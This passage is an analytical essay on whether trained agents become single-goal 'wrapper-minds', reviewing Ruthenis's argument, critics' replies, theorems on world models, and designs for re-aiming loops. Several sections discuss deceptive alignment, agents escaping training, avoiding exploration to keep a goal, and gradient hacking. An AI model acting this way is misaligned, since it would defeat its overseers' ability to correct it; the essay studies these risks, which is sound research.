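Ruthenis's other main claim in the essay is that a strong agent will pursue its target and nothing else. The argument for this claim relies on training under hardship. Suppose the delivery robot has picked up a habit of pausing at windows. When its battery is full, the pauses don't prevent any deliveries, so the habit survives. Then the company runs some training episodes in which the robot has barely enough charge to reach the mailroom. In these episodes, pausing makes the delivery fail, so training weakens the habit. According to Ruthenis, the more a goal distracts from the target, the more strongly training weakens it.

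The same reasoning applies to missed opportunities. A robot that passes a free charging point without using it will sooner or later run out of power on a delivery it could have made. Training should therefore give it a tendency to collect any resource that might help and spend all its resources on deliveries. Ruthenis concludes that the agent will maximize its target "at the expense of everything else".

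The argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Scarcity counts against a rival goal only when the agent acts on that goal at a bad time. A robot that pauses at windows only when its battery is above 80 per cent might pass every low-battery test, and shard theory predicts habits that depend on circumstances in this way. To train the habit out, the company would need shortages that arrive without warning after the robot has paused. These shortages would also have to be fairly common, because training does very little to correct a habit that causes one failed delivery in 10,000.

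### From many heuristics to one goal

The argument so far has covered which agents training favours, but not how training could produce them. Ruthenis describes one way in *Value Formation*. The agent starts with a good world model and a collection of heuristics, each of which recommends actions in response to some part of the model. Together, the heuristics earn, say, half of the available reward. Because the environment is too complex for fixed heuristics, training then gives the agent a general-purpose search, which serves as the heuristic generator. The search takes the world model and a description of a desired state, and returns actions that should bring that state about.

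Ruthenis gives several reasons why training won't immediately produce a wrapper-mind by connecting the search directly to the reward function. The agent's world model may not contain whatever the reward depends on, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Even if it does, the heuristics contain a lot of practical knowledge that isn't in the world model, so an agent that suddenly ignored them would perform worse. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it won't make such a change. Building a usable description of the reward would also take many updates, and the search would contribute nothing in the meantime.

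Instead, the heuristics come to control the search, because that helps immediately. They can determine which problems it works on, as when pain makes a person think only about stopping it. They can bias the search itself, as when someone avoids thinking about plans that involve something they fear. Or they can override its result, as when a person jumps back from a sudden danger.

The search then gradually gains control over the heuristics. It is more useful if it can draw on the information they contain, so training reinforces working out what they do. The agent can observe when they activate, or imagine situations and see how they respond. From this it infers what each heuristic seems to be for, which is usually something local. Chess heuristics, for example, refer to positions and pieces, not to whatever reward the agent got for winning.

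Finally, the agent combines these local goals into more general ones, a process that Ruthenis calls value compilation. Suppose one heuristic steers the delivery robot to doors marked MAIL and another steers it to rooms with pigeonholes. The robot notices that both usually bring parcels to places where people collect their post, and it adopts delivering parcels to such places as its goal. It no longer cares about signs or pigeonholes for their own sake, so in Lisbon it can look for wherever people collect their post. Ruthenis's own example is a man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows, decides that he really values status, and would then happily swap them for yachts and champagne.

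Ruthenis expects agents to keep compiling because a single goal is quicker to consult than a long list, stops the agent from working against itself, and still gives guidance in unfamiliar surroundings. Some goals may never combine, such as a preference for certain fruit and an opinion about comma use, so the agent has to trade them off against each other.

The order of events matters too. In another of Ruthenis's examples, a person who likes pictures of spiders and facts about spiders concludes "I like spiders", then moves to a country with many spiders and discovers that they are afraid of having spiders nearby. This person may end up liking spiders from a distance. Someone who had felt all three reactions from the start might instead have concluded that spiders are interesting but unpleasant.

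The account addresses a gap that Ngo and others saw in shard theory by explaining how a collection of shards could develop a steadier aim. The mechanism is only a proposal, though, and every stage of it could go differently. The agent might guess wrongly about what its heuristics were for, or some heuristics might interfere with the process in ways that preserve them. Ruthenis admits that the final goal probably won't match the one that training rewarded. The heuristics were only a proxy for that goal, so a goal compiled from them would also be a proxy.

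That admission limits the whole argument. If every proxy fails in some environment, then so does the one the agent ends up with. Ruthenis claims only that the proxies get closer to G as training goes on. Ruthenis expects them to improve in step with the agent's ability, because a more powerful generator pursues its goal harder, so a slightly wrong goal lowers the score more. An agent that never tries behaviour closer to G should stop improving. Others should become a little more capable, then a little better aimed, and so on, until they understand their training well enough to manipulate it. Ruthenis also allows that the process may stop halfway, as it did in humans, who can act single-mindedly for a while when something matters enough to them but mostly don't.

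### What theorems show about capable agents

A proof that good performance in varied conditions requires a single internal goal would settle much of the dispute. The nearest result, a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns an agent's knowledge rather than its goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can always see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and faces rules that never change. These rules are given by P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal can be a chain of steps, such as "reach the lift, then the third floor, then the mailroom", or a choice between chains. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

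The agent also has to be good at these goals. For every goal up to depth n, where n is more than 1, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. An observer who sees only how such an agent responds to different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the robot bets. Suppose a lift button works with some unknown probability. The observer asks the robot either to turn left first and then have the button work at most k times in 100 presses, or to turn right first and then have it work more than k times. A competent robot picks the option more likely to succeed. If it turns right for every k up to about 70 and left for larger k, the button must work about 70 per cent of the time. The observer can infer this probability from the robot's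 choices, so the information must be somewhere in the robot.

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error on an event with a 50 per cent probability is at most about 7.5 percentage points. For an event with a 1 per cent probability, the limit is about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about it. Agents that only care about the next step need no world model, and Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that performs perfectly whatever the probabilities are. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models. The average error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

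This supports the general idea that an agent needs internal structure to be widely competent, but that structure is a world model, which shard theory already assumes. The theorem can't derive a single goal, because the goal is one of its inputs. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems: planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model, and their method finds the world model from a policy and a goal. An agent that meets their conditions will pursue whichever goal it is given, which makes it nearly the opposite of a wrapper-mind. Richens and colleagues also point out that they have shown only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

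The theorem also deals with a different kind of variety, many goals in one environment, whereas Ruthenis imagines one goal in many environments. Richens and colleagues mention a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt that is closer to Ruthenis's case. It shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a model of causes and effects. The 2024 theorem requires more knowledge than the 2025 one, but it too only establishes what the agent must know.

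In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, provided that δ is less than one half. The proof for agents with limited sight also shows that the test goals may require knowledge only for the first choice. Since there is no deadline, an agent can make that choice and then wander at random until it has tried the action often enough. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

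Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closest to the re-aiming loop. Its agents need only do well on average over a set of prediction tasks. If the tasks come from several regimes, meaning periods with different rules, an agent that does well must have internal state that tracks which regime it is in. Noticing when the rules have changed is part of what a re-aiming loop requires. The loop also requires a standard for deciding which heuristics to correct, and in these proofs the standard comes from the tasks. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never test.

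We don't yet know whether an agent that steers well must also contain a search. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, an essay on LessWrong, asks this about systems that "robustly" steer distant parts of the world into a small range of states. The description it started from left out "robustly", and an added note thanks Thane, presumably Ruthenis, for pointing this out. The word matters because a fixed heuristic can steer very well as long as conditions stay the same.

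## The reply that an agent can adapt without one fixed target

Most of the people who argued with Ruthenis accepted that a capable agent must be able to work out what to do in unfamiliar surroundings, but denied that it needs a single fixed target to do so. Ruthenis's position changed a good deal during their exchange in the comments under *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*.

### Selecting hard enough

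Ruthenis's most persistent critic, the commenter who had asked which outer loop he meant, first objected that no experiment could count against his claim. If somebody trains a competent agent and it doesn't pursue R, Ruthenis can always answer that the environments weren't varied enough, or that training stopped too soon. The claim then amounts to "if we select hard enough to get an agent that pursues R, we will get one".

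Ruthenis agreed but didn't think this was a problem, arguing that each training scenario contains some information about R, which training builds into the agent. A perfect training process would specify R completely. Real training processes approximate the perfect one, so the agents they produce should approximate an agent aimed at R.

The critic disagreed with nearly every step. Information about R can enter an agent's world model without changing its goals. An agent could even know R's exact code and use it only to avoid further updates. The perfect process may also be irrelevant in practice. If removing the last wrong goal takes a trillion episodes, an agent that settles on a proxy during the first million has plenty of time to become clever enough to escape its training. Or the constantly changing environment might prevent any stable goal from forming.

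An agent that pursues some other goal X could also earn high rewards because it sees that doing so is useful. Ruthenis thought such an agent would in effect have turned itself into one that pursues R. It would act differently only in situations where it stopped pretending, and more varied training would leave fewer of those. The critic answered that the agent's goal would still be X, and that nobody can train an agent on every situation it might meet.

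The critic is right. The agent is dangerous because of the situations in which it would stop pretending, and good training scores reveal nothing about those situations. Ruthenis then dropped the perfect process and turned to the argument from limited memory. That argument isn't circular, but it leads only to a heuristic generator, and most of the remaining discussion was about what the generator would be used for.

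### Abilities that serve whatever goal is plugged in

nostalgebraist had already argued, six months earlier, that abilities and final goals are largely separate. On this view human capabilities are "general and powerful tools" that people can plug into many different subgoals, and the tools work without a fixed goal in charge of them. Someone who can read a map can use it to reach a wedding or a burglary. An agent with no wrapper could have the same chess routine as a wrapper-mind, so broad competence is poor evidence that an agent has one fixed goal at the top. nostalgebraist also thought human values are open to revision in a way a wrapper-mind's goal is not, because people come to love things they once knew nothing about, and can lose a faith and regain it.

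Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on nostalgebraist's post, distinguished two claims. An AGI might itself be a wrapper-mind, or it might start out as something else and later build one, because an agent with a single fixed goal would waste fewer of the universe's resources. Nesov agreed that human values don't have the wrapper structure and that human-like AGIs might lack it too, but thought it would be wise for them to build wrapper-minds eventually. Turner replied that these arguments were very little evidence for wrapper-minds, and that as far as Turner knew, nobody had ever observed a trained network with a unitary goal active in every context. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, pointed out that an agent without a fixed goal need not resemble a person, since it might make paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat and make staples from then on. This is a good reason not to assume that flexible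 values are safe, but it doesn't affect the argument about abilities.

Ruthenis's critic used that argument against the claim that the generator must rank above the shards. A shard economy could call the generator as a temporary subroutine, store the new heuristics alongside the old ones, and carry on as before. An ordinary shard could make the call, using a rule like "in an unfamiliar place, think about how to get back to a familiar one". In the hospital, the delivery robot's rule for strange buildings would call the generator to work out how post travels there, and the generator would produce the rule about following the porter.

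Ruthenis asked what such an agent would use the generator for, since an agent whose goals are all tied to familiar contexts has none to give the generator in an unfamiliar one. The critic answered that some shard will still activate there, perhaps one for finding out which actions are possible, just as a language model still responds to a strange prompt. An agent with the fixed goal "win" is no better off, because it doesn't know in advance what counts as winning. A game that looks like a shooting game might reward players for standing still for 30 seconds, or for piling up all the guns and burning them. Either agent has to try things and see what earns a reward.

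Ruthenis then described an agent that trains on thousands of games and then wins unfamiliar ones. Ruthenis argued that some component of the agent must take in a model of the new game and produce a goal for it. If those goals are nearly always close to winning, the component must contain a general representation of winning. The critic thought this component looked exactly like a bunch of shards. In the critic's example, the agent sees two teams, red and blue, all carrying guns, and tentatively starts shooting at the other team because that has led to rewards in similar scenes. Ruthenis asked how the two descriptions differed in practice.

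An agent that represents winning in general and one that relies on familiar scenes may play the same way in games that resemble earlier ones. They should play differently when a familiar scene comes with an unfamiliar rule. Suppose a notice before the game states that the team with the most of its own players shot wins. The first agent should change its play at once, whereas the second should start by shooting at the other team as usual, unless it also has a shard for obeying notices.

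Ruthenis argues that an old, strong habit would override a newly made rule, and the subroutine reply still has to account for this. Another learned habit could solve the problem by giving new rules extra weight in unfamiliar situations. The generator's new rules would then take priority over older shards in those situations, but nothing would need to control the agent all the time.

### Agents that training leaves unchanged

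Ruthenis starts from the premise that training moves toward agents that need little further correction. His critics pointed out that many quite different agents need none. An agent that stops exploring or breaks out of the training process receives no corrections, whatever it wants. A shard economy that wins every game in the training set also receives none.

Another commenter described this using fixed points, which are settings of a network that training leaves unchanged. There may well be a fixed point at which the network pursues reward directly, but training won't necessarily move toward it. The commenter compared this to genetics, where the frequency of each gene variant in a population can stay constant even though no pressure drives other populations to the same equilibrium.

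Ruthenis replied that a shard economy that always points at R behaves like a wrapper-mind aimed at R, while one that doesn't earns less reward than a wrapper-mind would. In the second case, training will turn the shard economy into a wrapper-mind as long as a series of small improvements leads there. But the critics doubted that such a series exists, and even if it does, it has no effect if the agent never tries the behaviour that would earn more reward.

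One commenter illustrated this with an R that gives a large reward for taking drugs. An agent that always refuses to try them earns less than a drug user, but training never penalizes it for refusing, so it can keep refusing indefinitely. Only the guaranteed exploration that the textbook theorems assume would reliably change it, which is a much stronger condition than training in varied environments. Researchers already struggle to make image classifiers withstand every possible small change to a picture, and there are vastly more possible histories of the world than such changes.

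The update rule shows how large the effect is. Suppose an agent chooses between a familiar action that earns 0.5 and an untried one that earns 1, and let p be its probability of choosing the better action. If a single adjustable number sets the odds, the average push that REINFORCE gives toward the better action is

p(1 − p)(1 − 0.5)

When the agent's chance p of taking the better action is 0.5, the average push toward that action is 0.125. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.0005, or 250 times weaker. Even this average is misleading, because all the push toward the better action comes from the one episode in a thousand in which the agent takes it. In the other 999, the reward of 0.5 makes the familiar action more likely. If the agent starts with a chance of one in 100,000 per episode and trains for 10,000 episodes, the chance that it never finds the better action is about 90 per cent.

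Ruthenis's main critic relied on the same fact. Ruthenis had written that if a generator served the wrong ends, "there should be gradients" for destroying or redirecting it. The critic replied that feedback depends on what the agent actually does, and that a gradient it would have received in some other situation has no effect. Ruthenis conceded the point, saying he was more used to thinking about systems that learn by prediction and sometimes forgot about exploration. He added that any agent on its way to general intelligence would have to be curious enough to hit on strategies as odd as inventing technology, and so would find most such opportunities. This only partly answers the objection because, as the critic noted, most exploration leads into a desert or off a cliff. A smart agent therefore has to be selective, and could be very curious about machines but never try drugs.

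The critic gave further examples, arranged from simple agents to sophisticated ones:

- An agent has bad luck on the left branch of a fork and learns a low estimate of what lies there. From then on it goes right, or doubles back if it enters the left branch by accident, so it never corrects the estimate.
- A chess program trains against schoolchildren. In novice mode it earns a little each turn for keeping the two sides' pieces balanced, and it learns to avoid any line of play in which either side could be checkmated. It never learns to win in expert mode.
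- A chatbot gives worse answers to Chinese speakers and gets lower ratings from them. It learns to steer conversations toward English.
- A web-browsing agent once read that conspiracy theories are dangerous. It leaves every page about them, notes how it got there so as not to return, and becomes superhumanly well informed about everything else.

In each case, the agent changes which experiences it learns from. The critic compared this to mode collapse, a common failure in image generators that train against a detector of fake pictures. A generator can fool the detector more often by getting better at every kind of picture, but it is easier to produce only the kinds it is already good at. An agent can likewise improve the match between its goals and its rewards by changing its goals, or by staying in situations where the two already agree. The critic saw deceptive alignment, in which an agent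 behaves well during training to protect a different goal, as a sophisticated form of the same behavior.

Ruthenis didn't see the continuity between deceptive agents and agents that have merely stopped exploring, arguing that a deceptive agent keeps earning rewards and becoming more capable, whereas one that stops exploring gets stuck and never becomes an AGI. That fits the chess program, but not the web browser, which avoids one subject and keeps improving at everything else. A narrow refusal may barely slow an agent's progress, so agents with untested goals don't have to stagnate. Apart from mode collapse, though, these cases are thought experiments, and they show only that exploration can leave a wrong goal in place, not how often it does.

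### The cost of reasoning from a goal

A different objection was that an agent that chooses its actions by explicit search would be too slow to compete in a complex environment. Training has much more computing power than the agent, so it would be more efficient to do the search during training and give the agent the results.

Ruthenis answered that an agent can combine planning with habits. A person may plan to make coffee without planning each muscle movement. A planner can treat any reliable habit as a single action, which leaves it far fewer sequences to consider. With ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 movements, but only 1,000 sequences of three habits.

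The commenter accepted this, but said that people who work this way still aren't coherent optimizers with one objective. Ruthenis agreed, though he thought each run of human problem-solving resembles a wrapper-mind. Over longer periods people's targets change all the time, and they value some of that inconsistency as part of being human.

So the computation that search requires doesn't rule out an agent that plans occasionally. But a planner that takes its goal from whichever shard is active needs no more computation than one with a permanent goal, so this doesn't favour a fixed target. The commenter who had raised the fixed points suggested that the planner without a permanent goal might need less memory. A network that comes up with "win this game of Go" when it sees a Go board wouldn't have to store R. The commenter didn't think this was decisive, since the agent's world model might contain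 R anyway.

### A boat that likes making loops

Much of the exchange was about CoastRunners. In the real case, the boat circled in a lagoon, where it kept earning points, and seldom reached the finish line. The critic offered this as an example of an agent's behaviour shaping its training. The boat earned points when it looped by accident, the points strengthened looping, and constant looping left it few chances to be rewarded for finishing.

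In Ruthenis's version of the game, only winning earns a reward, but the agent has somehow come to like making loops and makes one before every race. It prefers artful loops to clumsy ones. The question is whether it would get better at making them.

Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, and the agent's chances are as follows.

| What the boat does first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| No loop | 90% |
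| Short loop, artful or clumsy | 80% |
| Long loop | 60% |

If the agent makes long and short loops equally often, the average push toward short ones is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 0.05, so its loops get shorter. Artful and clumsy short loops win equally often, so the push toward artful ones is zero. As Ruthenis predicted, the agent's skill at looping stagnates while its loops shrink until they disappear.

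The stagnation follows from the set-up, but the disappearance needs another assumption. If the agent never skips its loop, training never compares 80 per cent with 90 per cent, and the boat keeps making the shortest loop it ever tries. If loops don't affect the result, they can stay any length. The critic added that a habit is a circuit in the network's parameters and stays there until something overwrites it. Training might in theory remove it given unlimited time, but no real run lasts that long.

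The agent could get round this by making its chance of winning depend on how artful its loops are. Suppose it tries harder to win after an artful loop than after a clumsy one, and so wins 90 per cent of the time after artful loops and 70 per cent after clumsy ones. The push toward artful loops is then 0.05, as strong as the earlier push toward short ones. This is a form of gradient hacking, in which an agent influences how training changes it. Ruthenis argued that only a very advanced agent could do this, since it must know it is in training, understand what rewards do and be able to judge its own loops. To become that advanced, it would first need a long period in which training improved it only at winning. The critic had meant only that habits formed early tend to persist and affect what the agent experiences later.

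The outcome could be different if the agent learns within an episode. A network with memory can improve during a race while its parameters stay the same, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. A boat controlled by such a network could make several loops, each a little better than the last, and then win the race. If the training algorithm gives more credit to actions closer to the reward, it will strengthen the later, more skillful loops more than the early ones. The boat could then get better at looping from race to race.

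Ruthenis doubted that the agent would develop this ability for loops, since it wouldn't help the boat win. He also argued that even if the agent did develop it, its looping would fall behind its steering. Suppose practice within a race usually improves the boat's steering and looping by 10 points each. When steering happens to improve by 15 points, the boat is more likely to win, so training strengthens whatever made the agent learn so quickly. A 15-point improvement in looping doesn't make a win more likely, so over many races the agent gets better at learning to steer but not at learning to loop.

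This is convincing if the two kinds of learning are separate. If they share machinery, an agent that has become quick at learning to steer will also be quick at learning to loop, and late in training it will make better loops than it used to, although no reward ever depended on them. Ruthenis himself said that the generator would be a general tool and that only its use would become narrow. The critic thought this was almost unavoidable. An agent that must win by designing a fast boat in one episode and by training a pilot in another has to be able to ask for help with almost any subgoal, and once it is working on "build a fast boat", thinking about the race may only distract it. On this account, training limits how often the agent applies its abilities to loops, and only to the extent that loops make it lose races, but it doesn't stop the abilities from growing.

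The critic also objected that Ruthenis's set-up was unrealistic, since an agent that learned only when it stumbled on a win would be hopelessly slow. Many reinforcement learning algorithms therefore use a value function V, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. At each step, they compute a temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward on this step, s and s′ are the states before and after it, and γ, usually slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Even if r is zero, δ is positive when the agent reaches a more promising state than expected, and the algorithm then reinforces the action the agent just took. The critic argued that any training capable of producing an AGI would need something like this mechanism, and that the mechanism would also let an agent reinforce itself in directions that R doesn't favour.

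The second part of this claim needs qualifying, because V also learns from rewards. If artful loops never lead to more wins, V should eventually stop favouring them. Its errors can last a long time where the agent seldom goes, as at the fork with the unlucky left branch. Learning by prediction is a clearer case because it involves no reward. The critic compared it to a baby who reaches for a bottle, misses, and corrects the next attempt by comparing the intended movement with the actual one. Ruthenis thought that the baby's inborn learning circuitry makes that correction, and that an artificial agent wouldn't start out with anything similar, though he agreed that it might develop such a mechanism later.

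### Food, mates and fitness

Evolution is a real case that both sides can argue over. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Animals pursue food, rest, safety and mates, all of which usually go along with fitness. The critic asked what would happen if an animal learned that it could clone itself and so raise its fitness enormously. An animal whose goal was fitness in every context should change its behaviour to take advantage of this, whereas one that cares about food and mates would have no particular desire to do so and should carry on as before. The two animals would behave in much the same way in ordinary conditions, so the cloning case supplies the sort of practical difference that Ruthenis had asked for.

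Humans are the closest thing to a test case. They can plan for almost any purpose, and many know how inheritance works, yet few organize their lives around having as many descendants as possible. The critic imagined a mutation that permanently directed a person's planning toward fitness. Evolution might favour such a mutation, but small genetic changes probably can't produce it, and human societies now change much faster than genes do. Ruthenis replied that humans spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers, which gave evolution time to shape them, so a training process should likewise have time to work on an agent's generator before the agent can interfere. The critic answered that despite all that time, human planning still serves whatever goal a person gives it.

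The example is good evidence that a long process of selection can produce a general planner without making the selection criterion its goal. It is weaker evidence about artificial agents, because gradient descent, unlike genes, can directly adjust the parts of a network that hold its learned concepts. Ruthenis could also repeat his claim from the post that humans stopped halfway.

The critic drew a second comparison with evolution, against Ruthenis's claim that an agent's goals get closer and closer to G during training. Natural selection favours individuals that do better than their rivals, but this doesn't mean a population's average fitness keeps rising in absolute terms. If birds choose the most brightly ornamented mates, bright feathers spread whether or not they help the species to grow. Similarly, the circuits that win out inside an agent need not be the ones that would bring it the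 most reward. This comparison is less apt, because the average REINFORCE update does point in the direction that raises expected reward. But this holds only for small changes to the agent's present behaviour, and the reward can rise while the goal behind the behaviour stays the same.

### Where the two sides converged

Near the end of the exchange, the critic listed how Ruthenis's position seemed to have changed. Ruthenis was now arguing mainly about how agents behave in conditions like those of training, and less about whether they have a wrapper. He expected an agent either to get closer to the target or to stop improving, though he had earlier seemed to expect steady progress. The target was now a natural interpretation of what the rewards were for, rather than R itself. The argument applied only when the reward at the end of an episode was the only source of updates. The critic was sceptical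 of most of these claims but no longer disagreed very much, and had always thought that an agent would probably come to value something correlated with R.

Ruthenis accepted the last item, and said he hadn't considered other kinds of training when he wrote the post. He still held that, at a given level of ability, only certain internal structures can produce certain behaviour. The critic thought this claim needed an extra premise about which structures networks tend to learn, because two agents with different top levels could behave identically in training and differently elsewhere. Ruthenis replied "Yes, absolutely" when the commenter who had raised the fixed points suggested a more modest reading, that varied training is one force toward wrapper-minds among several.

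They also agreed that they still disagreed about whether an agent's abilities can grow in directions that the training loop doesn't reward. Ruthenis thought this would require either gradient hacking or very good learning within episodes, and that both come late. Until then, he expected the agent's generator to improve only through use for rewarded ends. The critic replied that the agent could learn more slowly, as long as it did so before training gave it a goal that holds in every context, and that such goals probably come late too. The agent's own goals also don't have to conflict with the rewards, since better general problem-solving serves both. Which development comes first depends on how strongly R selects compared with the agent's own choices, and neither side had measurements of that.

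## Where a re-aiming loop could sit and how it could fail

Ruthenis and his critics argued about whether training would build a re-aiming loop inside an agent, but such a loop can also sit outside it. In either place, the loop has to detect that behaviour may have gone off target, compare the behaviour with some representation of the target, and change the heuristics responsible.

When the delivery robot leaves a parcel at the fire exit, a tenant detects the mistake and complains. A manager looks up where the parcel should have gone and compares that with where it went, and engineers change the robot by retraining it. Any of these steps can fail. Nobody complains if a passer-by takes the parcel. The manager may check only the sensor on the mailroom door, which a thrown parcel also trips. Retraining may change nothing if the robot never tries a door halfway along the corridor.

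| Design | Detects | Compares | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues during use | A fixed scoring rule or reward circuit | The same rule or circuit | The learning algorithm |
| The agent contains the loop | Learned machinery that registers failures | A goal the agent learned or received as an instruction | The agent's memory, or its heuristic generator |
| People edit the agent | Users, test questions, monitors inside the network | People, or a model that grades answers for them | Further training, or direct changes to the network |

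### Training that continues during use

Brains keep training for as long as they are in use. Steve Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026), divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, starts out producing useless output and learns within a lifetime. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which runs on rules that the genes specify. When a person is undernourished, for example, these rules produce hunger and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. Byrnes thinks squirrel and human cortexes learn in vaguely similar ways, and that the animals turn out so differently largely because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

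The Steering Subsystem can correct habits throughout life, but it has little to compare them with. Inborn rules can't refer directly to a concept that hasn't formed yet, so Pope and Turner's point about the fear of death applies equally to debt, popularity, soy sauce and anything else a person has to learn about. People born blind care about others too, but they probably represent other people in quite different circuits from sighted people, so an inborn rule tied to a fixed location in the brain would miss their concept of "person".

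Engineers who want an AI to value trees face the same difficulty. They might want to reward it according to the number of trees in its world model, but before training they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees. Gradient routing, a recent training method that confines some of what a network learns to a chosen region, may give them rough control over where the network represents trees.

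A fixed circuit can still respond to simple sensory patterns. Mice, for example, have an inborn circuit that makes them run from a dark blob expanding overhead, which often means a diving bird. Byrnes argues that this circuit must rely on the brainstem's own visual processing, because the genome can't specify in advance which neurons in the visual cortex will come to respond to such blobs. One commenter on Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022) guessed that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

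Byrnes proposes a way to bridge this gap in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Suppose a spider skitters past someone who is daydreaming. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to the movement, makes the person jittery, and forces their attention onto whatever is moving, so they start thinking about the spider. Elsewhere in the brain, a learning algorithm that Byrnes calls a short-term predictor learns which thoughts accompany the reaction. The predictor can then trigger the reaction by itself, so the person gets nervous when somebody mentions a spider behind them.

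If this is right, a fixed circuit can become linked to learned concepts without having their locations built in. But it becomes linked to whatever correlated with the detector's output. The detector responds to harmless spiders and centipedes, and misses venomous spiders that keep still, so the fear is only a proxy for danger. People can also override such circuits, as when they starve themselves for a cause.

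gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slower kind of correction, in which an outer process judges by final results while a faster inner one learns from cheaper signals that may mislead it. One of gwern's examples is a group of 30 agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in the shooting game Quake. During each game, the agents learned from points for flags and attacks. After each set of matches, an outer process looked at who had won and replaced the weaker agents with altered copies of better ones. The alterations included how much each event in the game was worth to the agent. An agent that piled up points but lost matches would therefore die out eventually, although nothing in the process worked out what it was doing wrong.

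The outer process is slow because it receives so little information. gwern compares it to running a business when the only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt, which gives one yes or no for millions or billions of decisions. The process also needs a population whose members vary and can be copied. Companies fit this poorly, since a successful firm can't clone itself and a failing one as large as Sears may take decades to close. A company with a thousand delivery robots could replace the worst with copies of the best. The outer process offers no protection against a single powerful system whose first serious failure can't be undone.

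### A loop inside the agent

An agent can also learn to correct itself while its parameters stay fixed. In another of gwern's examples, a network with memory repeatedly goes through a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, and the reward occasionally moves to the other arm. A network without memory can do no better than picking an arm at random or always choosing the same one. A network with memory can learn to count its recent failures and switch arms after a certain number.

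This small loop does all three jobs. An empty arm signals trouble, the reward is the standard, and the network's memory changes what it does next. The rule for switching has to balance speed against false alarms. If the correct arm pays out on 80 per cent of visits, a network that switches after one failure will wrongly abandon it after a fifth of visits. Three failures in a row happen by chance 0.8 per cent of the time, but a network that waits for three takes longer to respond when the reward moves.

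The loop is still a heuristic that training shaped for one kind of change. If the reward moved to a third arm, the network might switch between the first two indefinitely. The loop also depends on receiving a reward signal. A delivery robot whose memory tracks that signal could no longer check its behaviour against it once the company removed the sensors that supplied it in training.

Agents that receive their goal as an input avoid part of this problem. A person can find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and then arrange to ship books abroad by Christmas. Both are real tasks that came up in a discussion of whether human planning accepts arbitrary goals. Similarly, if a robot accepted instructions, the company could send it to Lisbon with the order "take parcels to wherever people collect their post" and change the order without retraining the robot.

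If the loop checks progress against an instruction, the standard is outside the agent, but the agent still has to interpret it. If a robot learned the word "mailroom" in buildings where the mailroom was always at the end of the corridor, it may interpret the word as "the room at the end". It would then check its progress against the wrong goal. Following instructions is also a learned habit, which an older habit might override in unfamiliar conditions.

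### Editing the goal directly

People who understood a network well enough might be able to set its goal by hand. John Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Interpretability tools, which are used to study what a network's internal parts compute, would have to find both the network's concept of what the designers want, such as the user's intention, and the search process it uses to make plans. The designers would then make that concept the goal of the search.

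For this to work, the network must have learned a suitable concept and must plan with a general-purpose search, one that accepts different goals. The search must also control the decisions that matter, and its shortcuts must still work after the goal changes. Any of these conditions could fail.

*The pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues that a network might have a concept of what people care about, but that it could be very fuzzy. The robot's concept of a mailroom might be good enough for ordinary offices but leave it unclear what counts as one in a hospital. Wentworth expected that designers would probably have to build the target from the network's concepts rather than find it ready-made among them. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values".

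A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that the systems we care about would plan with such a search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then whatever proposed those plans has already done most of the selecting. If the robot's habits propose ten routes that all lead to the end of the corridor, giving its search a new goal won't get the parcel to the mailroom.

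Wentworth answered that a search can make its own shortcuts. A program looking for a route through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to estimate which moves are promising. This works for any destination. Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish is fast because it has specialized ways of judging which moves are likely to win. If its goal were to have as many pawns as possible, those judgments and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Both examples are sound. How easily an agent can be re-aimed depends on how much of its skill is specific to its present goal. The robot could still use its map and its skill with doors if its destination changed, but not a habit of favouring the far end of every corridor.

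The first commenter also asked what the designers would replace. Something in a person keeps giving their planning new goals. If designers could swap that part for a fixed concept without crippling the system, the commenter asked, why wouldn't gradient descent have already put a concept of reward there? One possible reason is Ruthenis's point that training can't make such a large change at once. Wentworth replied that designers should fix only the "outermost call", the goal from which the search derives its other goals, and leave the search free to set subgoals. The commenter found this plausible for an agent built that way, but still expected real systems to depend more on habits suited to their training.

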